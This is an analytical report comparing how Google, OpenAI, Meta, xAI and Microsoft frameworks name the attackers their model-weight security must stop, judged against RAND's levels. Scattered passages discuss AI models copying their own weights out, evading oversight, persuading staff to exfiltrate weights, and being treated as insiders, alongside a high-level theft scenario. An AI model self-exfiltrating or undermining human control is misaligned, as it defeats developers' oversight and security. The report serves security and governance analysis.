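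In a footnote to the same passage of version 3.1, Google concedes that RAND's framework "is not specifically designed to address this case" but uses it because it knows of no better reference. The footnote is attached to the sentence before the one about self-exfiltration, so "this case" may mean the risks of AI research in general. Either way, the concession applies to self-copying, because RAND ranks attackers by money, staff, time, infrastructure and the access they start with. A model has no budget or criminal organisation behind it, but it runs on the company's machines, may have permission to write and execute code there, and can work around the clock.

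The nearest human equivalent is the insider, and some defences against insiders carry over. Limiting how fast data can leave the company works no matter who is sending it, and so does preventing any single account from releasing the weights. Sandboxes and searches for intruders, both examples for 2+, could also help. Background checks could not help, and an insider risk team trained to notice debts or resentment would need to look for different signs.

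Google's recommended security levels are least helpful where the danger of a model undermining human control would begin. A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness when Google can no longer rule out that it might significantly undermine that control. Google then assesses the model's risks periodically and, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. For the security of the model's weights, Google asks only whether the protection is adequate, for instance because of measures already in place. The recommended levels start at the higher research thresholds, and a model could well become good at evading oversight before it has sped up anyone's research.

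## How OpenAI requires security practices without ranking attackers

Unlike Google, OpenAI doesn't use security levels. Its Preparedness Framework lists security practices required for its most capable models. It says these practices should protect against "external and internal adversaries", but doesn't specify how skilled, well funded or patient those adversaries might be. A second document, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, adds more specific controls but names only one kind of attacker, the insider. By contrast, OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a method for deciding which potential thieves to consider.

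| Document | When the security applies | Thieves it names | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | At High risk or above in any of four categories | "Relevant actors", with foreign disinformation groups as an example | Security hardened against exfiltration, with three suggestions for how |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | At High or Critical in any of three categories | "External and internal adversaries" | Six groups of practices for High, none yet specified for Critical |
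| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | For frontier models that the laws cover, whatever their abilities | "Insider threats" | Four groups of measures, described as non-exhaustive |

### The "relevant actors" of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels, from Low to Critical, in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI planned to rate each model with and without its safeguards. The rating with safeguards determined whether the company could release the model, and the rating without them determined how well it had to guard the weights. Using the rating without safeguards for security makes sense because safeguards do little once someone has stolen the weights.

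If a model reached High without safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company promised to harden its security "to prevent our mitigations and controls from being circumvented via exfiltration". OpenAI's security team would decide which measures this required. They might include limiting access to a short list of named people or running the model only in restricted environments.

The promise doesn't specify which thieves it covers, but two example scenarios at the end of the document show how OpenAI meant to identify them. In one, a new model reaches High in persuasion, and the company has to prevent theft by "relevant actors", which "would likely include foreign disinformation groups". In the other, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity and has to address theft by "all newly relevant actors". Which thieves OpenAI planned to guard against therefore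 depended on what the model could do, and it expected to add more as models improved.

This method gives little detail, but enough for a reader to criticize. It starts from the people who would want a given ability, much as Google does for CBRN, and like Google's approach, it overlooks thieves who would sell or publish the weights. The one example is also hard to place on RAND's scale. In its cybersecurity category, OpenAI describes Russian disinformation groups as low-level, "potentially state" actors who rely on bought tools and phishing. Such a group might be no more capable than the lone hacker (OC2), but with an intelligence service behind it, it could mount an OC4 operation.

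OpenAI also considered the risk that a model would steal its own weights. A model counted as Critical in autonomy if it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", so better security raised the threshold. OpenAI sketched two tests. The first was whether the model could get past any important layer of defence around its own weights. The second was whether it could persuade an employee to copy weights to a new location, which would be insider theft instigated by the model.

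### The six groups of practices in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dropped the example scenarios, along with the "relevant actors" in them. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, so an ability that once required protection against a named thief no longer triggers any security requirement there. Neither the change log nor *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing version 2, mentions that OpenAI stopped describing thieves this way.

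OpenAI requires the same security controls for a High model in any of the three remaining categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google, by contrast, recommends a higher security level for AI research than for weapons or hacking. OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, and security controls are the only safeguard it specifically requires for such a model. Rival developers and states would presumably be more interested in that model than terrorists would.

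The controls are in an appendix. They fall into six groups:

- threat modelling, in which OpenAI identifies its adversaries, maps the ways they could get at a model and keeps the analysis up to date
- defence in depth, from guarded data centres to encryption, including "Zero Trust", a design in which being inside the company's network gives nobody automatic access
- access management, which limits staff to what their jobs require and makes them log in with multi-factor authentication from managed devices
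- secure development and supply chain, with code reviews, checks on suppliers and approval from several people for changes to critical infrastructure
- operational security, with staff on call at all hours, prompt fixes for known flaws, simulated attacks and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses
- auditing and transparency, with regular outside audits and public summaries of the findings

OpenAI also says that its practices align with established frameworks and gives four examples. ISO 27001 is an international standard for running an information security programme, and SOC 2 is a kind of auditor's report on a service company's controls. NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security controls, and FedRAMP is its programme for approving cloud services. The two US government schemes have low, moderate and high levels, which depend on how much harm a breach would do rather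 than on who is attacking. OpenAI doesn't say which level it means.

OpenAI doesn't give a RAND level, a class of attacker, or a figure for an attacker's budget, staff or time anywhere in the appendix. Taken literally, "external adversaries" includes everyone outside the company, up to a leading state running a top-priority operation. Protection against such an operation would be SL5. OpenAI can hardly be promising that, so there must be a limit, but it doesn't say where. Google at least mentions in its cyber entry that states may want the model, and gives its reasons for not covering them.

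OpenAI is more exact about people who misuse its models than about people who might steal them. It mentions novices, terrorists and professional hackers, and sets out claims about misuse, safeguards that could support each claim, and ways to test them. One suggested test is red-teaming that measures "success per resources", which is roughly the resources an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. RAND's attacker classes rest on the same idea. OpenAI says its method for choosing security controls is similar, but it publishes no comparable claims or tests for theft.

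It isn't entirely clear how binding the security list is. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative and warns against treating its safeguards as definitive. But the security part begins "We will require the following practices", and the table of thresholds in the main text refers to it as the High standard. The more specific wording should probably prevail, since otherwise version 2 would contain hardly any firm security requirements. OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.

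### No security standard for Critical models

OpenAI has no such list for Critical models. In version 2, OpenAI says it will halt further development in each category until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Only one sentence describes what that standard should achieve, saying that OpenAI's approach "will need to be robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models.

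OpenAI's commitment to halt development does little against theft, because a model's weights already exist by the time it reaches the Critical threshold, and someone can copy them whether or not OpenAI trains the model further. Until OpenAI specifies the extra security that such a model needs, the framework's only controls are those for High. A model that is Critical in cybersecurity can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so states would have good reason to want it. The list of High controls does not indicate whether OpenAI wrote it with states in mind.

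OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the Astra model at that level in cybersecurity but still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" but did not specify which attackers these should stop.

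### The four rows of the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European rules. Its security chapter begins with audits and certificates, including SOC 2 Type II, in which an auditor checks that controls worked over a period of time. OpenAI then lists its protections in four rows.

| Row | Main measures | Attacker named |
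|---|---|---|
| Protection of unreleased model weights | Encryption in storage and in transit, monitoring, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one party, detailed logs, guarded buildings | None |
| Hardening interface access to unreleased model parameters | Access for authorised staff only, regular reviews, limits on the rate of access, monitoring | None |
| Insider threats | Screening and training of employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, models run in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted by default | Insiders |
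| Security assurance | Red-teaming, penetration tests, scans for flaws, audits, a team that responds to incidents at any hour | None |

"Unreleased" presumably refers to weights that OpenAI has not published. If it referred only to models that OpenAI hasn't launched, the first two rows would leave out the models behind its public services, whose weights are also valuable to attackers.

OpenAI has named insiders for longer than any other kind of thief. Its 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit mentioned "insider threat safeguards" for its weights. But the insider row in the new document mostly covers screening and detection. Approval by more than one party, the measure most likely to stop an engineer acting alone, is in the row on protecting weights.

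Version 2 of OpenAI's framework said only that access to models "may require additional approvals". OpenAI now goes further by listing multi-party approval among its access controls, though it doesn't say which actions need it. Google mentions preventing unilateral access only at SL3, above the level it recommends for CBRN and cyber. OpenAI may therefore protect some of its models better against a lone insider than Google's recommendation requires, even though Google says much more about attackers.

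The sandboxes in the insider row restrict outgoing connections, which makes it harder for an employee to send weights out of the company but also restrains the model. OpenAI may count its own models as insiders, as the industry task force drafting an SL5 standard does, but it doesn't say so.

The Frontier Governance Framework also sorts models into risk tiers. For biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical in version 2. OpenAI doesn't link its security measures to the tiers. It says it allocates security resources according to risk, so it may well guard a Tier 3 model more closely in practice. But the four rows are the same for a model that gives experts minor help and one that could help them develop a new pathogen.

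### Two documents in force, and no sign of a third version

When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The newer document applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework sets a higher bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Insiders are the only potential thieves that the two frameworks single out.

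Version 2 still appears to be the current Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI has said it will change the framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company considered the framework unsuited to the systems it was now building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said more mildly that the company would "evolve" the framework. On September 28, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for documenting the safety of training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers safeguards from research to release, but the company does not appear to have published a version 3 with it.

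The changes announced in August mainly concern the models themselves. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and has designed its networks so that one compromised service doesn't give access to the internet. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". Some of these controls would also hinder a human thief, but in describing its plans for the framework, OpenAI discusses monitoring, alignment and security and doesn't mention ranking human attackers.

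### Secrecy, flexibility and audits

Neither framework explains why OpenAI doesn't say which attackers it plans for, but version 2 suggests possible reasons. OpenAI requires detailed threat models inside the company and allows itself to redact what it publishes about its safeguards to protect safety or intellectual property. A full threat model would show thieves where the company thinks it is weak, so OpenAI has good reason to keep the details secret. That is a much weaker reason not to name a class of attacker. Thieves learn almost nothing useful from Microsoft's promise to stop "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", for example. The promise does imply that a state intelligence service might succeed, but such a service has better ways to find that out.

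OpenAI also wants to revise its threat models as technology changes. Attackers will have better tools, including AI models, and a hacker working alone may soon do what used to take a team. But this is a better argument against lists of practices than against naming attackers. That hacker would be OC3 on RAND's scale, so a goal of stopping OC3 attackers would keep its meaning as tools improve, while a particular login method might become useless.

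The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that outsiders can check practices, whereas a developer could claim a security level in good faith and be wrong. An auditor can find out whether a company encrypts its weights or lets former employees keep their accounts. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced a more direct test of its defences, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems.

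How much an audit shows depends on what the auditor compares the controls with. Under ISO 27001, an organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match, so a company could exclude intelligence services from its plans and still earn a certificate. Under Version 2, auditors should check "robustness against identified threats", so the audit does consider attackers, but OpenAI identifies those threats and doesn't make them public. OpenAI could publish the class of attacker it plans for and have auditors test its controls against that class.

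### Stein-Perlman's objection

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, criticised version 2 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thinks the directions in the security appendix are fine, but finds it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". He wants OpenAI to discuss which threats and actors it does and doesn't plan to withstand, an idea he takes from Anthropic's policy.

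He would also like OpenAI to publish the results of penetration tests, or at least to say that competent testers tried a particular attack and failed. Such results might be more useful than a list of attackers, because a company could name criminal groups as attackers it aims to stop while being far from able to stop them. A test shows how the defences performed, and if the company describes the testers' skill and the time they had, readers can work out roughly which attackers the result applies to.

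In Version 2, OpenAI promises to publish a summary of security findings and "key metrics". Stein-Perlman quotes this promise but still thinks the framework gives the public little visibility, which seems fair because OpenAI decides what the summary includes. He also asks for reports of past incidents. He writes that OpenAI has declined to share them before, and that outsiders learned only later that someone had stolen internal messages in early 2023.

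He also asked for stronger principles, such as making it very hard even for staff to download the weights. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published more than a year after version 2, partly meets this request with multi-party approval and restricted outgoing connections. It still doesn't specify which outsiders those measures should stop.

### Would these practices stop the criminal group?

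The organised criminal group is a good test of whether readers can infer from a list of security practices which attackers a framework covers. Suppose the group attacks OpenAI as described earlier, starting by deceiving an employee. Both of OpenAI's current documents list practices relevant to this attack.

| Step | What OpenAI lists | What a reader would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive an employee | Multi-factor authentication, managed devices, hardware-backed security for critical resources | Which resources count as critical, and whether an employee can still be tricked into approving a login |
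| Widen the access | Access by job function, divided networks, staff on call at all hours, multi-party approval | How many people can reach the weights, which actions need a second person, how quickly staff notice an intruder |
| Find a poorly guarded copy | Encryption in storage and in transit | How many copies exist, and who can get the keys |
| Get the file out | Limits on the rate of access, restricted outgoing connections where models run | How low the limits are, and whether they apply on every machine that holds weights |

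OpenAI has a safeguard against every step, so the group would have a harder time than against a company at SL1. Whether the group would fail depends on the right-hand column. For example, encryption in storage makes a stolen disk useless, but a model's weights normally have to be decrypted before it can run, so a group that controlled a machine running the model might not need the keys.

RAND's benchmarks don't show which attackers OpenAI's framework covers either, because its practices range from SL1 items, such as multi-factor authentication, to SL3 items, such as approval by more than one person. A company with SL2 security could truthfully publish most of what OpenAI has published.

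A practice is evidence of SL3 only if a company at SL3 is more likely to list it than a company at SL2. Suppose a reader initially thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be at either level. If, to use invented numbers, 95 percent of companies at SL3 and 80 percent at SL2 would claim to have layered defences, OpenAI's claim raises the probability of SL3 from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent. Multi-party approval is stronger evidence. If 90 percent of companies at SL3 but only 30 percent at SL2 would list it, that practice alone would raise the probability from 50 percent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30), or 75 percent.

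Stein-Perlman's "impossible" is therefore slightly too strong for the Frontier Governance Framework, but it is nearly right for version 2, which he was reviewing, because most entries there are as general as "layered defences". A reader can infer that OpenAI has taken measures against attackers like the criminal group, but not that those measures would probably stop it. A single exception, such as a contractor's account that can copy weights without a second approval, could undo most of the measures.

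OpenAI could give a much better answer by hiring a team with the group's skills, time and budget to try to take the weights, and publishing whether it succeeded. It could keep the team's methods secret. A single failed attempt would not prove much, because a team with a 30 percent chance of success would fail 70 percent of the time. Five such teams working independently would all fail only about 17 percent of the time.

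## How Meta treats attackers before and after its 2026 rewrite

Meta says less about thieves than Google or OpenAI. Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, named none (Meta, 2025). In version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, Meta promises baseline protection against "internal and external threat actors". That wording is as broad as OpenAI's, but Meta lists far fewer measures. Both versions mention states, but mainly as possible users of a dangerous model. Neither version 2 nor the main text of 1.1 refers to RAND's levels.

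Meta has long published the weights of many of its models, which leaves attackers no reason to steal them. But it has kept some of its newest models closed, so it now matters more which attackers it could stop.

By October 2026 Meta was rating new models under a later document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which it cites in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* that this framework, like version 2, has three risk domains and a rating of "moderate or lower".

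### State actors as misusers

Meta's threat scenarios describe how someone could cause a catastrophe with a model's help. Near the start of version 1.1, Meta says that these scenarios take account of "both state and non-state actors" and distinguish between high-skill and low-skill actors. None of the scenarios involves stealing a model, and two other passages show that the actors are misusers. Meta says it considered how various actors, including states, "might use/misuse frontier AI", and it defines threat modelling as working out how threat actors could "leverage" a model.

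Meta grades misusers by skill only in its chemical and biological scenarios:

- small cells with low or moderate skill, who could make known weapons of medium impact
- well-resourced groups with high skill, who could make a high-impact biological agent equivalent to known ones
- groups with extensive resources and high skill, who could develop a biological agent with new capabilities

Meta doesn't define the grades, and they seem to refer to laboratory skill rather than hacking. Meta doesn't name a state in any scenario, though a group with extensive resources could be one. The cyber scenarios have no grades. In most of them, Meta asks whether the model would make an attack much cheaper than buying the same service on the black market. One cyber scenario describes a model that could break into a well-protected company and take its most valuable intellectual property. Stealing Meta's own model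 weights would also fit that description, but Meta doesn't say so.

The grades do not affect security. Meta sets a model's security by how much the model would contribute to a disaster, so a model that helps amateurs and one that helps a large weapons programme get the same security if they have the same risk rating. Google argues that the security a model needs depends on the kind of people it would help.

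In version 2, Meta keeps the sentence about state and non-state actors but limits it to scenarios "involving human threat actors". It needed this limit because it had added loss of control, a risk domain in which the model itself may be the adversary. Theft can now also affect one of the risk ratings. Meta can rate a model critical for chemical and biological risk if it could contribute to an attack before full deployment, including in cases of "weight exfiltration". But Meta doesn't rank the potential thieves or say whether they include the states it considered.

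That definition of critical is hard to apply literally. A model is high risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to an attack, and nearly any such model could help a thief just as much. Almost every high-risk model would therefore also be critical, unless Meta thinks theft is unlikely enough to ignore. The likelihood of theft depends on who might try and how good Meta's defences are against them, and Meta publishes no estimate of either.

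### What each version requires for the weights

Meta has three risk levels, and the main security requirements are in a table that both versions contain.

| Risk level | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Development stops. Access is "strictly limited to a small number of experts", with protections against hacking or exfiltration | Development may go on if the risk is acceptable. Meta will "initiate protocols for heightened access controls" against tampering or exfiltration, under the oversight of named executives |
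| High | No release. Access is "limited to a core research team", with protections against hacking or exfiltration | Deployment with sufficient safeguards. Meta will start the same kind of protocols, along with "security protections" |
| Moderate (in version 2, "moderate or lower") | Release. Security depends on the release strategy | Deployment. Security depends on the deployment strategy |

In both versions, Meta limits its promise at the critical level to what is feasible and practicable. Neither version's table names an attacker. Meta's promise about "internal and external threat actors" appears later in version 2, in one sentence on baseline controls.

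The most important loss in the rewrite is the explicit limit on who may use the weights. The old wording, "a core research team", gave no number, but an auditor could ask who belongs to the team and whether anyone else has access. Google's first framework had a similar restriction at its level 2. The new wording, "heightened access controls", could mean the same restriction or just an extra login step for everyone who already had access. Meta also used to describe a result and now describes the start of a process. Its change log records the switch from stopping development to continuing it with mitigations, but not the change to access.

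In the text below the table, Meta explains that the security a critical model needs, including "strictly scoping down access to model weights", is incompatible with active development. Development requires a larger team to work with the model. Meta says it will continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It therefore still seems to believe that very few people should have access to a critical model, though it no longer lists this as a requirement.

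In version 2's table, Meta promises access controls and security protections at the high level, but at the critical level it mentions access controls and not security protections. This is probably a drafting error, since Meta is unlikely to intend weaker security for the more dangerous model. The only measure listed for critical models but not for high-risk ones is oversight by senior executives.

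Some of the changes are improvements. Meta now covers tampering as well as theft. It also says explicitly that a model's rating before safeguards determines its security, as OpenAI did in 2023. Under version 1.1, Meta could lower a high-risk model's rating to moderate by adding safeguards, and a moderate model's security only had to fit the release strategy. Meta also promises that the preparedness reports it now publishes with new models will include an overview of how it secures model weights and protects against external or internal threats.

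Meta also mentions that a model might exploit security flaws to copy its own weights out. It lists this among emerging risks that it can't yet measure well enough to include in its thresholds. Version 1.1 had no equivalent.

### What open release changes

When Meta publishes a model's weights, every attacker can get them, so publishing has to be safe against all attackers. Meta accounts for this when it tests safeguards. For a closed model, it considers adversaries who can only try to trick the model through requests. For an open model, it also considers people who can change the model's behaviour through further training.

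A thief who steals a closed model can also train it to stop refusing. Meta's safeguards for closed models may therefore have passed a test against a weaker attacker than the thief. In one of Meta's examples of an acceptable result, a model refuses or safely answers at least 80 percent of a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40 percent under typical attacks. These figures are of little use for predicting how a stolen copy would answer after that training.

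Meta partly acknowledges this dependence. For models it doesn't plan to release openly, it says its evaluation of safeguards takes into account their narrower availability and "the security measures in place to prevent unauthorized access". This is reasonable, since far fewer people can misuse a model that isn't available to download. But Meta may then judge a closed model safe partly because it expects thieves to fail, without saying which thieves it has in mind. If the security would stop a criminal group but not a state, the model is protected only from misuse by people who can't get it from a state.

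Theft can matter even for a model that Meta intends to publish. A thief who takes the weights before release gets whatever version exists at the time, perhaps one that hasn't had its safety training. When Meta is considering an open release, it also makes a more dangerous test version by giving the model extra training in the dangerous domain, to find out how capable someone else could make it. Outsiders could do the same training after the release, but stealing the test version would save them the work. If Meta finds that version too dangerous and cancels the release, it must then prevent anyone from stealing the model.

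Tampering is arguably a bigger problem for open models than for closed ones. An insider who secretly altered the weights just before publication could spread the change to everyone who downloaded them, and Meta couldn't recall those copies. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has a reason to protect them against insiders even when it doesn't need to keep them secret.

### Meta's closed models

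In version 1.1, Meta said it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". It dropped this statement from version 2, where it listed model weights among the things it may share, consistent with its framework. The day after version 2 was dated, Meta introduced Muse Spark, which *Introducing Muse Spark* describes as the first of a new family of models. An accompanying announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), says Meta's new standards apply to open, closed and controlled-access models.

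The first Muse Spark was closed, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin wrote in September that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but hadn't decided about 1.3, then its most capable model. Meta published the weights of the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer in August (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026) and those of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open in October. Muse Spark Open is presumably the planned release of 1.2, and *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) calls it the strongest American open model by some distance. Meta gave it additional safety training because its weights would be public, so someone who had stolen the weights before then might have a copy without that training.

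Three days earlier, Meta had released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models for running agents. Riley reports that Meta rates Muse Wonder Full's risk for chemical and biological threats "moderate or lower" with safeguards, but doesn't rule out that it would be high without them. Those safeguards include classifiers that run outside the model, so the lower rating holds only while Meta controls the weights.

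Version 2 only partly reflects this change in Meta's business. Meta added "closed release" as a way to deploy a model, separate from internal use, limited access for vetted outsiders and tests on a small share of users. It also introduced the baseline of weight security but doesn't say what the baseline contains. For a closed model rated moderate or lower, Meta's only statement in the table is that security depends on how it deploys the model. A company that keeps its best model private for commercial reasons will want to guard it anyway, but readers can't tell whether that protection is designed for a rival's spy, a ransom gang or a state.

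The baseline also applies to models "we release under this Framework". Read strictly, this leaves out a model too dangerous to release, so Meta's only promise that mentions attackers covers just the models it considers safe enough to launch. Meta does say that strong weight security is important while it develops a model that could enable a catastrophe, and the table's requirements for high and critical models would still apply.

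### A model too dangerous to release

Suppose Meta trains a model that could greatly help a skilled and well-resourced group produce a high-impact biological agent, and no available safeguard reduces the risk enough. If Meta rates the model high rather than critical under both versions of its framework, it would keep the model private under either one.

| Attacker | Version 1.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
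| Organised criminal group | Not named. Only the core research team has access, and Meta promises protections against hacking | One of the "external threat actors", but the baseline against them is for released models. Meta promises heightened access controls and security protections |
| State service | Considered as a misuser, but not named as a thief. The same access limit and protections apply | Considered as a misuser, but not named as a thief. The same controls apply as for the criminal group |

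Under version 1.1, the criminal group would have trouble with the second step of the attack described earlier. The first employee it deceived would probably not belong to the core research team, so the group would then have to reach someone who did, or an administrator's account. Its success would depend on protections that Meta doesn't describe. The group might face the same obstacle under version 2, but Meta no longer commits to keeping it in place.

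The limit on access would also help against a state service that tries to recruit an employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the service has a 1 percent chance of recruiting any given person who can copy the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is about 18 percent when 20 people can copy the weights (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 95 percent when 300 can (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Version 2 of Meta's framework mentions internal threat actors for the first time, but it drops the access limit, the measure that would do most to reduce the number of people who could become one.

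The state service has other routes, such as an unknown software flaw or a compromised supplier, and keeping the research team small does little to block those. In both versions, Meta promises protections "to prevent" exfiltration and makes no exception for states. As with OpenAI's "external adversaries", the promise must have a limit, but Meta doesn't say where it is.

Meta might later develop filters good enough to offer the model as a closed service. The heightened controls of version 2 would still apply, because they depend on the model's rating without safeguards. But the weights would have to be on the machines that answer users' requests, and more engineers would probably need access to those machines. A state attacker would therefore have more ways to reach the weights.

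## How xAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe attackers

xAI, Microsoft and Amazon describe attackers in words and don't assign numbered security levels to their models. From August 2025, xAI stated that its security was already sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models. In June 2026 it replaced that claim with a promise to keep a document identifying the attackers it plans for, including insiders and states. Microsoft promises to protect its high-risk models against most criminal groups and insiders, but names no attacker for the models it considers most dangerous. Amazon promises to prevent "unauthorized access" and describes its cloud security at length, but it doesn't say whom that security should stop.

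### xAI's pledge about non-state actors

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is now a subsidiary of SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI, as Banks (2026) reports in the newsletter *The Signal*. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, still carries the name xAI LLC and appears to be the company's current safety framework.

xAI first wrote about thieves in its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated February 10, and repeated the sentence ten days later in a second draft, *Risk Management Framework* (2025). Both drafts applied only to future models that xAI hadn't begun to develop, so they didn't cover the versions of Grok already in use. xAI planned to update the policy within three months but took six. In the updated *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August 20, it changed the sentence from a statement of intention to a statement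 of fact. It kept that statement in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, and removed it six months later.

| Version | What xAI wrote about theft | Aim or achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, February 10 and 20, 2025 | "intend to implement" standards "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor" | Aim, for future models |
| August 20, 2025 | "has implemented" standards sufficient to stop such an actor from stealing "its critical model information" | Achievement |
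| December 30, 2025 | The same claim, with encryption of weights, access based on job role, and real-time monitoring as examples | Achievement |
| June 30, 2026 | "will maintain a documented Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its measures are designed against | Promise to keep a document |

For ten months, xAI publicly claimed that its security could already stop a class of thief. None of the other five companies makes such a claim in its framework. Google recommends security levels for the whole industry, OpenAI lists practices it will require, and Microsoft describes the protection that certain models "will be" given. xAI cited no test or audit to support its claim. The three practices it added in December are sensible, but a company that could stop only a lone hacker might well have all three.

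xAI's pledge didn't depend on a capability threshold. This has an advantage, because the protection doesn't have to wait for a test to show that a model is dangerous. But it also means that nothing in the framework required better security as Grok improved. In December 2025, xAI had two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Both conditions concern how the model behaves when people use it normally. A model that knew how to make a pathogen but reliably refused to explain it would pass the first condition, although a thief could train the refusals away.

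The phrase "motivated non-state actor" is hard to place on RAND's scale because "motivated" doesn't indicate how capable the thief is. It fits both a hobbyist with a grudge and a ransom gang that has spent months on a single target. If xAI meant any non-state actor who seriously tries, it claimed to stop at least the criminal groups in OC3, and in stronger terms than RAND uses. RAND says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" such groups, while xAI called its standards "sufficient to prevent" the theft. Taken literally, the pledge also covered a large company with a spying operation on the scale of OC4, since RAND classes operations by their resources, regardless of who runs them. xAI probably didn't mean to go that far, and the most natural reading is that it pledged protection against OC3 outsiders.

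The pledge excluded states only by implication. xAI never wrote that an intelligence service might succeed, and it gave no reason for covering only non-state actors, whereas Google at least argues for its position on cyberattacks. The wording is also unclear about insiders. If a foreign service pays an engineer for a copy of the weights, xAI could describe the theft as the work of a state, and so outside the pledge. Restricting access by job role keeps the weights from employees who don't need them, but it doesn't stop theft by those who work with them.

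### xAI's Security Goal

In its June 2026 framework, xAI says its Security Goal will cover "sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats, state-sponsored actors and other foreseeable actors". It will review the goal at least once a year. The old pledge left open whether it covered insiders and states, and the new goal names both. Of the six companies' current frameworks, xAI's most plainly names states as thieves to be stopped. Google covers states only through a RAND level at its highest research threshold, and OpenAI and Meta cover them only through general words such as "external".

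But xAI no longer says how well its security works. As with Google's level 2+, it doesn't state how likely measures "designed to protect against" an attacker are to succeed. The list also includes very different attackers. "State-sponsored actors" could mean the routine operations of OC4 or the top-priority ones of OC5, which RAND thought no developer could yet stop. xAI doesn't say whether it aims to stop such an operation or only slow it down. It will presumably have to decide when it writes the goal, but it doesn't promise to publish the result.

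xAI says it based its security standards on NIST SP 800-171, the US government's requirements for contractors that hold its sensitive but unclassified information, and supports them with SOC 2 Type II evaluations. It lists state-sponsored actors among its possible attackers, but it doesn't mention SP 800-172, a supplement with additional requirements for organisations that face advanced persistent threats such as these. xAI may have adopted similar measures anyway.

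xAI does give a reason why states might want its models, in its discussion of misuse. It writes that frontier models working as agents can already give meaningful help with cyberattacks, and that they could speed up the operations of well-resourced attackers, including advanced persistent threat groups. Google, by contrast, relies on better defences to limit the damage if a state steals a model that is good at hacking. If xAI is right about how much such groups gain, it has good reason to count them among its potential thieves.

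Since August 2025, xAI has also guarded against people who copy a model's abilities without copying its weights, through distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. xAI says it has measures against the large-scale extraction of "reasoning traces", the working that a model writes out before it answers, because training on them can reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power than the original needed. It doesn't say who might do this, but a rival developer is the obvious candidate. Even excellent protection of the weights would do little to stop a rival, who needs only the model's output and can collect it through ordinary accounts.

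### Microsoft's high-risk models

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) in February 2025 and an updated *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) a year later. OpenAI's newer document has the same title. Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical before applying safeguards, and sets the model's security level by that rating. The statements about attackers are the same in both versions.

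| Rating | Examples of what the model can do | Security | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Give an expert some help with a known CBRN threat | "Robust baseline" protection if the model is advanced enough for Microsoft's first screening | None |
| High | Give a person with a science education meaningful help with a known CBRN threat, or do several days of general work on its own | "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | Criminal groups and insiders |
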